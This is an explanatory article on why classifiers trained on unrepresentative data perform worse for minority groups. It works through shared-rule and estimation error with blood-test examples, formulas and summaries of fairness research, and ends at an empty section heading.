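# Why classifiers trained on unrepresentative samples work best for the majority group, and how to detect it

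## Training samples, groups and error rates

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to a case based on measured facts about it. For example, it may label a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not, or a loan applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. Developers usually collect past cases with known labels and use an algorithm to find the rule that makes the fewest or least serious mistakes on them. If most of those cases come from one group of people, the rule tends to work best for that group and may be wrong more often for others. Developers often can't see this in the overall accuracy, because the same group usually supplies most of the test cases too.

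### From examples to a rule

The training sample is the collection of past cases, each a pair $(x, y)$. The features $x$ are the inputs, such as the pixels of an image or an applicant's income and credit history. The label $y$ is 1 (positive) or 0 (negative), where positive means only that the condition in question, such as a tumour, is present. The classifier $f$ guesses the label from the features, and $f(x)$ is its guess. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, defines accuracy as the probability that the guess equals the label and error as the probability that it does not.

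To rank one rule above another, the algorithm needs a penalty for each guess, which statisticians call the loss and write $\ell(f(x), y)$. Average-loss training means choosing, from all the rules under consideration, the one with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. With the simplest loss, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct guess, the average is the fraction of training examples that the rule gets wrong. Developers mostly use smoother losses, which are easier to minimise, and often add a term that penalises complicated rules. With the simplest loss and unlimited data, the best possible rule labels a case positive whenever more than half of all cases with the same features are positive.

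Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, in this average. If a group supplies 2% of the examples, misclassifying the whole group adds only two percentage points to the error rate.

A rule can do well on the training sample by fitting chance patterns in it, so developers also hold back a test set of labelled cases that they don't use to select the rule. The error on the test set estimates the error on new cases. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, stress that developers should not use the test set until the model is final. Developers usually split one dataset into the training and test sets, in which case a group that is scarce in the training set is about equally scarce in the test set.

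### Groups and their shares

A group here is a part of the population defined by one attribute, such as sex, age band, accent or hospital. A subgroup, such as women over 80, is defined by several attributes. A group's population share is its fraction of the people the classifier will classify, and its training share is its fraction of the training examples. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses $\gamma_g$ for the population share of a group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ for its training share, and treats the training share as something a developer can choose when collecting data.

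The majority group is the one with most of the training examples, and a minority group is one with few. The terms do not refer to social standing or share of the population. If women are half of a telephone service's customers but supply only a tenth of the recordings used to train its speech software, they are a minority group for that software.

### Kinds of error

A classifier with two labels can go wrong in two ways, and the costs are rarely equal. The missed-case rate (technical name: false negative rate) is the fraction of true positives that the classifier labels negative. The false-alarm rate (false positive rate) is the fraction of true negatives that it labels positive. How much each adds to a group's error depends on the group's base rate, the fraction of its members whose true label is positive. Writing $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the missed-case rate and $a$ for the false-alarm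 rate, the group's error is

$$e = b\,m + (1-b)\,a$$

A classifier screening 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease (a base rate of 10%), might miss 40 of the 100 and wrongly flag 18 of the 900 healthy patients. The missed-case rate is then 40%, the false-alarm rate is 2%, and the overall error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 5.8%. That overall rate can seem tolerable even though the classifier misses two in five sick patients. A rule that labels everyone healthy would be 90% accurate on the same patients but would miss all 100 cases.

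### Overall error as a weighted average

The same kind of averaging happens across groups. If the groups do not overlap and together cover the whole population, overall error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its population share:

$$E = \sum_g \gamma_g\, e_g$$

Rolf and colleagues state this for any loss that applies to one case at a time. One line of arithmetic shows how little $E$ reveals about a small group. Let a group with a population share of 5% receive a wrong answer every time, and everyone else a right one:

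$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$$

The classifier is 95% accurate. It would also be 95% accurate if every group had an error of 5%.

The formula limits how far a group's error can exceed the overall error. No group's error is negative, so $\gamma_g e_g$ cannot exceed $E$, and the group's error $e_g$ cannot exceed $E/\gamma_g$. For an overall error of 5%, the limits are as follows.

| Population share of the group | Highest error the group can have |
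|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

These figures assume that each group's error rate is weighted by its true share of the population. On a test set, the weights are the groups's shares of the test set, so the overall error rate looks too low if a group with a high error rate is underrepresented. Suppose a group is 20% of the population but 2% of the test set, and the classifier's error rate is 30% for that group and 4% for everyone else. The error rate on the test set is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 4.5%. In use, it will be 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 30%, or 9.2%.

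Poor results for a small group can also last longer. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), an analysis of law and incentives, points out that a disfavoured group tends to have less political and market influence and less money to contest wrong decisions.

### Three kinds of unrepresentative data

People call a dataset unrepresentative for several reasons, partly because the word is ambiguous, and the remedies differ. In papers from 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six different uses of "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) extended the survey to machine learning in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* and singled out a conflict between two of these uses. "Representative" can mean that the sample is a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or that it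 covers the population, with cases from every relevant part in any proportion.

Even a sample that matches the population perfectly can contain too few members of a small group. In such a sample of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2% of the population has 20 members, and a subgroup that makes up a tenth of that group has two. An algorithm can learn what is distinctive about the group only from those 20 people, and estimates from few examples are unreliable. Suresh and Guttag similarly argue that a model will probably be less robust for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even if the sample is drawn from the true distribution.

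In other samples, a group makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image classifiers. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They cite a 2017 study by Shankar and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India. Data from smartphone apps can also under-represent older and poorer people, and medical records may cover only patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to send for further tests.

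Suresh and Guttag use an invented example to distinguish wrong labels from scarcity. An engineer finds that her smile detector has a higher missed-case rate for women. She collects pictures of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. A colleague's program predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave earlier candidates, and it rarely marks women as suitable. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same source as the old. More examples can help with either form of scarcity because the fault is in who is in the sample, but if the ratings are biased, collecting more of them repeats the bias. A test set with the same ratings would not expose that bias either.

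Wrong labels do not always harm the group that has them. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) studied eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with an attribute such as sex or age. In each pairing, they relabelled 25% of one group's sick members as healthy. They trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all on correct labels. In the five pairings where images gave the weakest clues to a patient's group, accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Jones and Glocker explain that a classifier that cannot tell the groups apart applies the same rule to both, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. As groups became easier to recognise, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy. A group with wrong labels may therefore show no excess of errors, and an excess alone does not show whether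 the cause is wrong labels or too few samples from that group.

### Imbalance between groups and between classes

Machine-learning writers also use "imbalanced data" for a shortage of one class, usually the positives. For example, fraud is rare among card payments, regardless of who makes them. A sample can have a shortage of one class without a shortage of one group, or the reverse. The table shows three samples of 10,000 examples, with two groups, A and B.

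| Sample | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members of B, equal base rates of 20% | 1,800 | 7,200 | 200 | 800 |
| Equal groups, positives rare in both (2%) | 100 | 4,900 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Equal groups, base rates of 30% and 3% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 150 | 4,850 |

In the bottom row, group B supplies half of all examples but only 150 positives, fewer than in the top row, where it supplies a tenth of all examples. Counting the members of each group would not reveal this shortage. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat unequal group sizes and unequal base rates as separate causes of a gap between the groups' missed-case rates. They prove that, under certain conditions on where each group's positives lie, either cause alone produces a gap, which can remain in large samples.

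Base rates can differ between groups even in a good sample, because a disease may really be more common in one group. Jones and Glocker add that such a difference can have an unfair cause, such as unequal access to healthcare, and that we cannot tell from the data alone whether a classifier should use it.

### Hardt's essay and its legal counterpart

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt explained the problem to general readers in the September 2014 essay *How big data is unfair*. Hardt argued that there is always proportionally less data about minorities, however large the dataset, so predictions about them tend to be worse. Patterns that hold for the majority may also be false for a minority, so a rule fitted mainly to the majority can be wrong for everyone else. Hardt's example was a program that sorts user names into real and fake. Real names may be short and common in one culture but long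 and unique in another, and a program trained mostly on names from the first will tend to classify real names from the second as fake. Hardt also warned that a 5% overall error may conceal a 50% error on one group, which is possible for any group of up to a tenth of the population, as the table of ceilings above shows. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher who works with social scientists, discussed the essay in a talk the same year. An excerpt in The Living Library's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* includes Wallach's conclusion that the standard aim of "good performance on average" may work against people in the minority.

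*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016) examines how Title VII, the US ban on employment discrimination, applies when an employer's software disadvantages a group without anyone intending it. Courts can accept such a practice as a business necessity if it predicts job performance, and Barocas and Selbst feared that this would excuse much data-driven hiring. They thought existing law could deal better with models that are too inaccurate than with models that accurately reproduce existing inequality. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, addressed to the federal employment commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) described a firm whose few successful older employees have different credentials from its many successful younger ones. Software trained on the firm's records is unlikely to value the older workers' qualities as highly.

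That example depends on the two sets of credentials being different. Hardt attached the same condition to the 2014 essay, saying that the harm disappears where the majority's pattern also holds for the minority. If the same features predict success equally well at any age, records of young employees are also good evidence about older ones. A group's small share of the training data is therefore a reason to check its error rates, but it does not show that they are high. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) supports this with experiments across a range of datasets and models, in which a group's training share was crucial to its results in some cases and made no difference in others.

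## Why one shared rule follows the majority

When the relationship between features and labels differs between groups, using one rule for everyone means that some people are classified by a rule that fits others better. The errors this causes in a group are its shared-rule error. They would remain even with unlimited data, because they come from the rule that minimizes average loss.

### One cut-off for two groups

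Suppose a blood test for a disease gives each person a score $x$, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. Majority members, who make up 90% of the training examples and of the population, have the disease if they score above 0.5. Minority members, the other 10%, have it only if they score above 0.7. The classifier uses only the score and labels a person positive if it is above a cut-off $t$.

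With a cut-off of 0.6, the classifier misses the sick majority members who score between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of their group. It also wrongly flags the healthy minority members who score between 0.6 and 0.7, again a tenth. Each group's error is the distance between $t$ and the correct cut-off for that group, so the overall error is

$$E(t) = 0.9\,|t-0.5| + 0.1\,|t-0.7|$$

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.51 corrects the labels of 1% of the minority, or 0.1% of everyone, but mislabels 1% of the majority, or 0.9% of everyone. This adds nine new errors for each one it removes, and the ratio stays the same up to 0.7. Lowering the cut-off below 0.5 increases errors in both groups. The overall error is therefore lowest at $t = 0.5$.

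| Cut-off | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.52 | 2% | 18% | 3.6% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 20% | 0% | 18% |

At the best cut-off, the classifier is 98% accurate, and all its errors are false alarms about healthy minority members who score between 0.5 and 0.7. These errors affect 20% of the minority. Since 70% of the minority is healthy, the group's false-alarm rate is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, while its missed-case rate is zero. If the minority's correct cut-off were 0.3, its error rate would still be 20%, but all the errors would be missed cases.

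A more elaborate rule based on the same score would do no better. Among people who score 0.6, nine in ten are sick members of the majority, so the rule with the fewest errors labels everyone with that score positive. A classifier built for the minority alone could use a threshold of 0.7 and make no mistakes, so the minority's entire 20% error rate is shared-rule error.

Suresh and Guttag call the problem aggregation bias. Their example is HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and between the sexes. A single model that predicts complications is therefore unlikely to be best for any group, even if all groups are equally common in the training data.

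### More data, other shares and another penalty

The cut-off of 0.5 mislabels about 20 of the 100 minority members in a sample of 1,000 people, and about 20,000 of 100,000 in a sample of a million with the same mix. A larger sample only brings the chosen cut-off closer to 0.5, because every extra minority example comes with nine from the majority.

The best cut-off stays at 0.5 as long as the minority's share of the examples, $p$, is below half. Raising the cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7 changes the overall error at a rate of $(1-p) - p$, or $1 - 2p$, which is positive for any share below half. Going from 10% to 40% minority examples would therefore change nobody's label. At exactly half, every cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the same overall error of 10%. Just past half, the best cut-off jumps to 0.7, and the original majority has all the errors.

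The jump comes from counting every mistake equally. Suppose instead that the penalty for a wrong label is twice the distance between the person's score and the correct cut-off for their group, so that near misses cost little. The average penalty in each group is then the square of the distance between $t$ and the group's correct cut-off, and training minimises

$$0.9\,(t-0.5)^2 + 0.1\,(t-0.7)^2$$

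With this penalty, the lowest point is the weighted average of the two correct cut-offs, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. Neither group gets its own best rule, but the minority has an error of 18% and the majority only 2%. The lowest point moves steadily as the mix changes, reaching 0.56 when the minority supplies 30% of the examples. The smooth losses that developers mostly use tend to shift gradually like this, so a moderate change in the mix can help even if the minority stays below half.

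### What each training step does

A developer could find a single cut-off by trying every value. That is impossible for a neural network, which may have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. Each step uses the gradient, a list of how fast the average loss rises as each weight increases, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. With $\theta$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $\nabla$ for the gradient, a step is

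$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\bigl(\nabla L_1(\theta) + \nabla L_0(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $L_1$ is the sum of the losses on majority examples and $L_0$ is the sum on minority examples, both divided by the total number of examples $n$. The gradient is therefore the sum of one term from each group, and a group with few examples usually has a small term.

With the squared penalty, the majority's term for the cut-off $t$ is $1.8(t-0.5)$ and the minority's is $0.2(t-0.7)$. The cut-off moves up when their sum is negative and down when it is positive.

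| Current cut-off | Majority term | Minority term | Sum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.54 | −0.10 | −0.64 | up |
| 0.51 | +0.018 | −0.038 | −0.02 | up |
| 0.60 | +0.18 | −0.02 | +0.16 | down |
| 0.90 | +0.72 | +0.04 | +0.76 | down |

At 0.60 the majority's term is nine times as large as the minority's, and the step moves the cut-off further from 0.70, where the minority has no errors. A run that starts at 0.90 passes 0.70 and continues down to 0.52. A step helps the minority at the majority's expense only between 0.50 and 0.52.

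A group's term also depends on how badly the current rule does on that group's examples. Once a network gets most majority examples right, they contribute less to the gradient, and the minority examples it still gets wrong make up a larger share. A network that can fit both groups therefore tends to learn the majority's pattern first.

Two sets of experiments show this order. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) describes a network trained to recognise four handwritten digits, two common and two rare. Accuracy on the common digits rose early. Loss on the rare digits increased at first, and accuracy on them improved only after about 100 steps. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that accuracy on the rarer class fell to 0% early in training before it recovered. In both cases the minority was a class, which is an extreme case of groups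 having different patterns because the majority's label is wrong for every member of the minority. A group whose pattern overlaps with the majority's should be affected less.

### The full model and the majority-only model

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, extended this reasoning to models with any number of weights. They compared two models: a full model, trained on everyone, and a majority-only model, trained as if the minority did not exist. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so they asked how far apart the settling points $\hat\theta$ of the full loss and $\hat\theta_1$ of the majority's loss can be. They proved that, under certain conditions, each settling point of one loss has exactly one partner among those of the other, with

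$$\|\hat\theta - \hat\theta_1\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

The left side is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights. $\tau$ is an upper bound on the slope and curvature of the minority's loss $L_0$, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority's loss near the points where training settles.

The theorem requires that:

- wherever the majority's loss is almost level, it curves clearly up or down in every direction;
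- the curvature of both losses changes gradually as the weights change;
- $\tau$ is small compared with $\delta$ and with the other constants in the theorem;
- the settling points are not too close to the edge of the region under study.

Since $L_0$ is the sum of a few losses divided by the total number of examples, $n$, halving the minority's share roughly halves both $\tau$ and the bound. The bound can be loose. For the squared-penalty cut-off, the bound is 0.44, while the true distance is 0.02 (from 0.50 to 0.52).

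The requirement that the loss curve clearly in every direction is the hardest to accept for large networks, which often have many directions in which the loss barely changes. Bachoc and colleagues reply that adding almost any small penalty on the weights removes perfectly flat directions. However, $\delta$ may then be tiny and the bound too large to be informative, so evidence that the theorem is relevant to real networks must come largely from experiments.

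The main experiment used photographs of trucks and automobiles, with most of the automobiles removed so that they made up about 3% of the sample. The researchers first trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million weights, on the majority's loss alone, meaning only on trucks. They then trained that model on the full loss until its weights had nearly stopped moving toward their final values. This took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the training examples) over 30 runs. The weights moved a distance of only about 0.6% of the length of the full model's weight vector.

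Such a small difference can matter because the percentage treats all weights alike, while a few of them may affect only the minority. Suppose the blood-test classifier has a second feature $g$, equal to 1 for minority members and 0 for everyone else, and labels a person positive if $x - wg > 0.5$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the minority's error from 20% to zero and leaves the majority's labels unchanged, since $g$ is always 0 for them. If $w$ were one weight in a large network whose weight vector had a length of 33, this change would alter the weights by only 0.6%. Bachoc and colleagues call the closeness of the two models "deceptive" because the difference between them is exactly what the minority's examples contribute.

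Training also covers this short distance slowly, because the gradient is tiny near the majority-only model. In the squared-penalty example, with a step size of 0.01, the cut-off takes about 160 steps to go from 0 to 0.50 and about 230 more to cover 99% of the remaining 0.02.

The figure of 469 epochs describes an unlucky run that reaches the majority-only model before making any progress on the minority. From an ordinary random start, ResNet-18 reached 99% overall accuracy on the same task after about 100 epochs, and 99% accuracy on automobiles after about 140. The extra training needed was therefore usually closer to 40% than 500%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would still have stopped training too early.

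### How long the minority takes to catch up

Bachoc and colleagues measured the same delay in other data. They counted the epochs until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and the extra epochs the minority needed to reach 90%. In one series they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only 50 of the 5,000 training images in one class. The extra epochs were 145% to 450% of the first count, depending on the network. The delay shrank as they kept more of the images and disappeared when they kept 80%.

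In census data used to predict high income, the minority was women with high incomes, who made up 3% of the sample, and the extra training was 416%. Every member of this minority has a positive label, so its accuracy is one minus the missed-case rate for women. In satellite images used to tell rivers from motorways, the minority was the bluish pictures, also about 3% of the sample, and the extra training was 45%. The bluish pictures are the only one of these minorities that the label does not help to define, and their delay was by far the shortest. The larger figures are therefore a poor guide to the delay for a group such as an age band, which includes people with either label.

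The delay also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent takes small steps where the gradient is small. AdamW, a common alternative, rescales the step for each weight, and Muon rescales the steps for whole blocks of weights. A simplified AdamW that always moved the cut-off by 0.01 would move it from 0.50 to 0.52 in two steps.

Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, compared idealised versions of these optimisers and derived upper limits on the time before training can begin to favour some minority over the majority. If the minority's influence on the loss halves, the limit for plain gradient descent quadruples, while the limits for the rescaled methods only double. These are worst-case limits, so they do not prove that the rescaled methods are faster on every problem.

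The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In one, a network was trained to distinguish lodgepole pine from all other forest types. Aspen, which made up 1.6% of the data, was a minority hidden among those other types. Early in training, the network classified 51.40% of aspen cases correctly with plain gradient descent and 63.93% with AdamW, compared with 88.25% and 90.99% of majority cases. In a small language model, the loss on the rarest 5% of word pieces rose throughout training with plain gradient descent, but rose and then fell with AdamW and Muon.

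Bachoc and colleagues had found that AdamW left the relative delay about the same overall. When they kept 50 images, it lengthened ResNet-18's delay from 292% with plain gradient descent to 465%. This is compatible with the other result because AdamW also brings overall accuracy to 90% sooner, and the delay is a percentage of that shorter time. An optimiser can change how soon a network learns the minority's pattern but not which cut-off has the lowest average loss, so it cannot help if the features give no clue to a person's group.

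### Whether a more flexible model escapes the compromise

A model needs features that distinguish the two groups, and enough flexibility to use those features, to predict well for both. In the blood-test example, the single extra weight $w$ is enough, because the minority's pattern is the majority's shifted by 0.2. If low scores rather than high ones indicated disease in the minority, a weighted sum of $x$ and $g$ would fail, because a higher score moves the sum in the same direction in both groups. The model would need a term that combines the two features, such as their product. Neural networks and collections of decision trees can learn such combinations without a developer having to specify them.

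Larger networks also caught up sooner in the experiments by Bachoc and colleagues. With 50 images of the rare class, a network of about half a million weights needed 450% extra training to catch up, while one of 42 million needed 145%. They advise using larger networks and training them for longer, but warn that large models can also pick up misleading correlations.

Their own results with XGBoost, which adds decision trees one after another, suggest a further reason for caution. As they added trees to a model trained on the census data, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% on the training examples, but on the test set it rose from 53% to 60% early on and then stayed there. The later trees fitted the particular women in the training sample without learning a pattern that held for others. This is estimation error from having too few examples, and a bigger model or longer training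 does not provide more of them.

Researchers have also studied overparameterised models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples and can fit every example exactly. In some early experiments, larger models did worse on minority groups, while in others they did as well or better. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed the question mathematically, using a simplified two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second is trained. The network could not tell the groups apart, because their features had the same distribution and the groups differed only in how those features related to the outcome.

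When the task was to predict a number, enlarging an overparameterised network reduced the minority's error or left it unchanged. The minority's error was higher when the groups' patterns differed more and when the majority's share was larger. The finding that enlarging the network did not increase the minority's error depends on the type of model. Maity and colleagues first used ordinary linear regression, where the minority's error could grow with the number of parameters, but they switched models because this disagreed with experiments on real networks.

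For classification, a larger network always reduced the majority's error, but its effect on the minority's error depended on how far the groups' true patterns differed. Each pattern is a list of coefficients, one per feature, and can be drawn as an arrow. Identical patterns point the same way, and opposite ones are 180° apart. The larger network reduced the minority's error if the angle between the arrows was less than 90° and increased it if the angle was more.

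Geometry makes this plausible. If the features vary equally in all directions and the labels contain no noise, the fraction of cases on which the two groups' rules disagree is the angle between them divided by 180°. That is a third of cases at 60° and two thirds at 120°. A larger network may just fit the majority's pattern more closely, which helps the minority if the two rules agree on most cases and harms it if they do not. Maity and colleagues left the theory of the classification case open. They warned developers against treating model size as a way to help minority groups, and considered dedicated corrections, such as discarding majority examples, far more effective.

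*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares one pooled model with separate models for each group, using forms of linear regression that can be solved exactly. The pooled model could produce a wider gap between the groups' errors, even when the groups were equal in size. This tended to happen when the model had more parameters than examples. In some cases where certain features varied only within the minority, the minority's error stayed higher however many parameters the model had.

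### When the mechanism does not operate

If the correct cut-off is 0.5 in both groups, the overall error is $|t - 0.5|$ regardless of the groups' shares, and the same rule is best for both. The patterns only need to agree on the cases that occur. For example, if the correct cut-offs were 0.5 and 0.7 but no minority member scored between them, the difference would affect nobody.

Pooling can even help a group when the patterns match. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained a network to tell low digits from high ones. They gave wrong training labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green. Separate networks for the two colours had clearly different error rates. A single network did about equally well on both, because it learned a pattern from the cleaner red examples that also held for the green. Even when the patterns match,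 errors can still differ if the features vary differently in the two groups and examples are limited.

Different patterns do no harm either if the features reveal each person's group and the sample has enough examples of each group. Maity and colleagues regard identical features as the worst case because a flexible model can otherwise fit the groups almost separately. Weak clues to a person's group may not be enough, though. Suppose a marker unrelated to the score appears in 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority. Because the majority is nine times as large, only 31% of the people with the marker belong to the minority. The cut-off that minimises total errors is therefore still 0.5 for people with or without the marker, and the minority's error remains 20%.

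If the marker appears in only 5% of the majority, 64% of the people who have it belong to the minority, and the best cut-off for people with the marker is now 0.7. The minority's error falls to 4%, the majority's rises to 1%, and the overall error falls from 2% to 1.3%. But a training algorithm has to learn this cut-off from a sample, and among 1,000 people, only about 25 have both the marker and a score between 0.5 and 0.7. About 16 of them are healthy people from the minority, and 9 are sick people from the majority. If chance changed those numbers to 12 and 13, moving the cut-off to 0.7 would no longer reduce the errors in the sample.

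## Why few examples mean more errors, and which errors

In the last blood-test example, the choice of cut-off for people with the marker depended on about 25 people in a sample of 1,000. In about 7% of such samples, 0.5 happens to produce fewer errors than 0.7, so training picks the wrong cut-off. In a sample of 10,000, the choice depends on about 250 people, and training almost never makes this mistake. Unlike shared-rule error, this estimation error shrinks as developers add examples with the same mix of groups.

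### The cost of learning a baseline

The arithmetic is simplest when the task is to predict a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Suppose the features have the same effect on everyone, but each group has its own baseline, so that members of one group stay longer by a fixed amount. For person $i$ in group $g$,

$$y_i = \beta x_i + b_g + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta x_i$ is the effect of the features, $b_g$ is the group's baseline, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. No rule can predict the noise, so $\sigma^2$ is the irreducible error.

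Assume that the full sample is large enough to pin down $\beta$. To learn the baseline, the developer subtracts $\beta x_i$ from each member's outcome and averages what remains over the group's $n_g$ members. The result is the true baseline plus the average of $n_g$ noise terms. The sum of those terms has a variance of $n_g\sigma^2$, and dividing a sum by $n_g$ divides its variance by $n_g^2$, so the estimated baseline has a variance of $\sigma^2/n_g$. A new member brings fresh noise as well, which makes the expected squared error

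$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_g}$$

The extra term depends only on the group's own count. With 9,500 majority examples and 500 minority examples, it is 19 times larger for the minority. This ratio depends only on the mix, but the size of the gap between the groups also changes with the total number of examples, as three samples with the same 95-to-5 mix show.

| Sample size | Minority examples | Extra error, majority | Extra error, minority |
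|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.1% of $\sigma^2$ | 20% of $\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.11% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

In the largest sample, the smaller group's extra error is 19 times the larger group's but still adds almost nothing. The extra error grows when the group needs more than its own baseline. If a linear model must learn $p$ separate coefficients for the group, the extra error is roughly $p\,\sigma^2/n_g$. With 100 coefficients, the extra error is 20% of $\sigma^2$ for the group with 500 examples and about 1% for the group with 9,500.

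Estimation error also affects cut-offs. A developer who fits a separate blood-test cut-off for the minority must place it between the highest-scoring healthy member and the lowest-scoring sick member in the sample. The midpoint between them misses the true cut-off by $1/(2n_g)$ on average. In a sample of 200 people with the earlier 90-to-10 mix, the expected error is 2.5% for the 20 minority members and about 0.3% for the 180 majority members. The minority's 2.5% is still far lower than its 20% error under the shared cut-off.

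A separate rule can be less accurate for a group than the majority's rule. If a group's baseline differs from the majority's by $d$, using the majority's baseline adds $d^2$ to the group's squared error however large the sample is, while learning a separate one from the group's $n_g$ examples adds $\sigma^2/n_g$. The separate baseline is therefore better only if the group has more than $\sigma^2/d^2$ examples. If $d$ is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, the group needs more than 100.

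### How many similar people a prediction rests on

*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) turns this calculation into a measure for individual patients. A patient's effective sample size is the number of patients with identical features whose average outcome would have the same variance as the prediction for that patient. In the baseline example above, this number is $n_g$.

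They tried it on records of 1,214 heart-attack patients, of whom 28 were in shock on arrival at hospital. In a linear model that used age and shock, the effective sample size for patients in shock was between 25.2 and 28.0. The other 1,186 patients helped to establish the effect of age but provided almost no information about the effect of shock. Adding shock to an age-only model that predicted death within 30 days greatly reduced the effective sample size for patients in shock and slightly raised it for most others. The larger model may be closer to the truth for patients in shock, but its predictions for them are less certain.

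*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) derives similar formulas for models that predict the risk of a yes-or-no outcome. On the scale such models use internally, the variance of a person's estimated risk is inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the width of an uncertainty interval takes about four times as many patients. For a foot-ulcer model developed on 453 patients, the average 95% interval was 8 percentage points wide, but the interval for one rare combination of risk factors ran from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 points or less would take 9,126 patients.

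They also calculated what to expect from a kidney-injury model developed on 795 intensive-care patients. The average interval was 13 points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients. The average probability that a patient's estimated risk would fall on the wrong side of the treatment threshold was 10% for White patients and 19% for Asian patients. An interval's width also depends on the patient's level of risk and other features, so group counts alone do not explain these differences.

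Measures of a model's overall performance can fail to show how much its predictions for individuals depend on the sample it was fitted to. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes 100 models of ovarian cancer risk that differed only in the random sample used to fit them. With 400 patients per sample, a new patient's estimated risk varied across the models by 22 percentage points on average. With 10,000 patients, it varied by 4 points. The share of models whose recommendation about surgery differed from the majority's fell from 6% with the smaller samples to 1% with the larger ones. Overall measures of performance were fairly stable across the sample sizes.

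A better algorithm cannot always make up for missing examples. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that the number of minority examples limits the performance of any algorithm on the hardest problems in a given family. On easier problems, where the groups' patterns mostly agree, majority examples can largely substitute for the missing minority ones.

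### Groups missing from the sample

A random sample of $n$ people contains nobody from a group with population share $\gamma_g$ with probability

$$(1-\gamma_g)^n$$

A random sample of 1,000 people has a $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, chance of including no one from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Another 37% of samples contain exactly one member. A developer would need to sample about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. If a population has fifty groups of this size, a sample of 1,000 will miss about 18 of them on average.

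The extra feature $g$ in the blood-test classifier is 1 for minority members and 0 for everyone else. If the sample has no minority members, $g$ is always 0 and its weight $w$ has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for $w$ is zero at every step and training leaves $w$ at its starting value. If that value is zero, minority members get the majority's cut-off. If it is random, as in a neural network, they get an arbitrary cut-off, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks $w$ towards zero. A test set from the same source may also contain no minority members, in which case the test results won't include any errors on them.

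If the sample contains only one minority member, a flexible model can memorise that case without learning the group's pattern. Suppose the member is healthy and scores 0.60. A decision tree could add a branch that labels minority members negative if they score between 0.59 and 0.61. The training error is then zero, but the tree still applies the majority's rule to minority members outside that range, so a healthy one who scores 0.65 gets a false alarm.

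### Memorised exceptions

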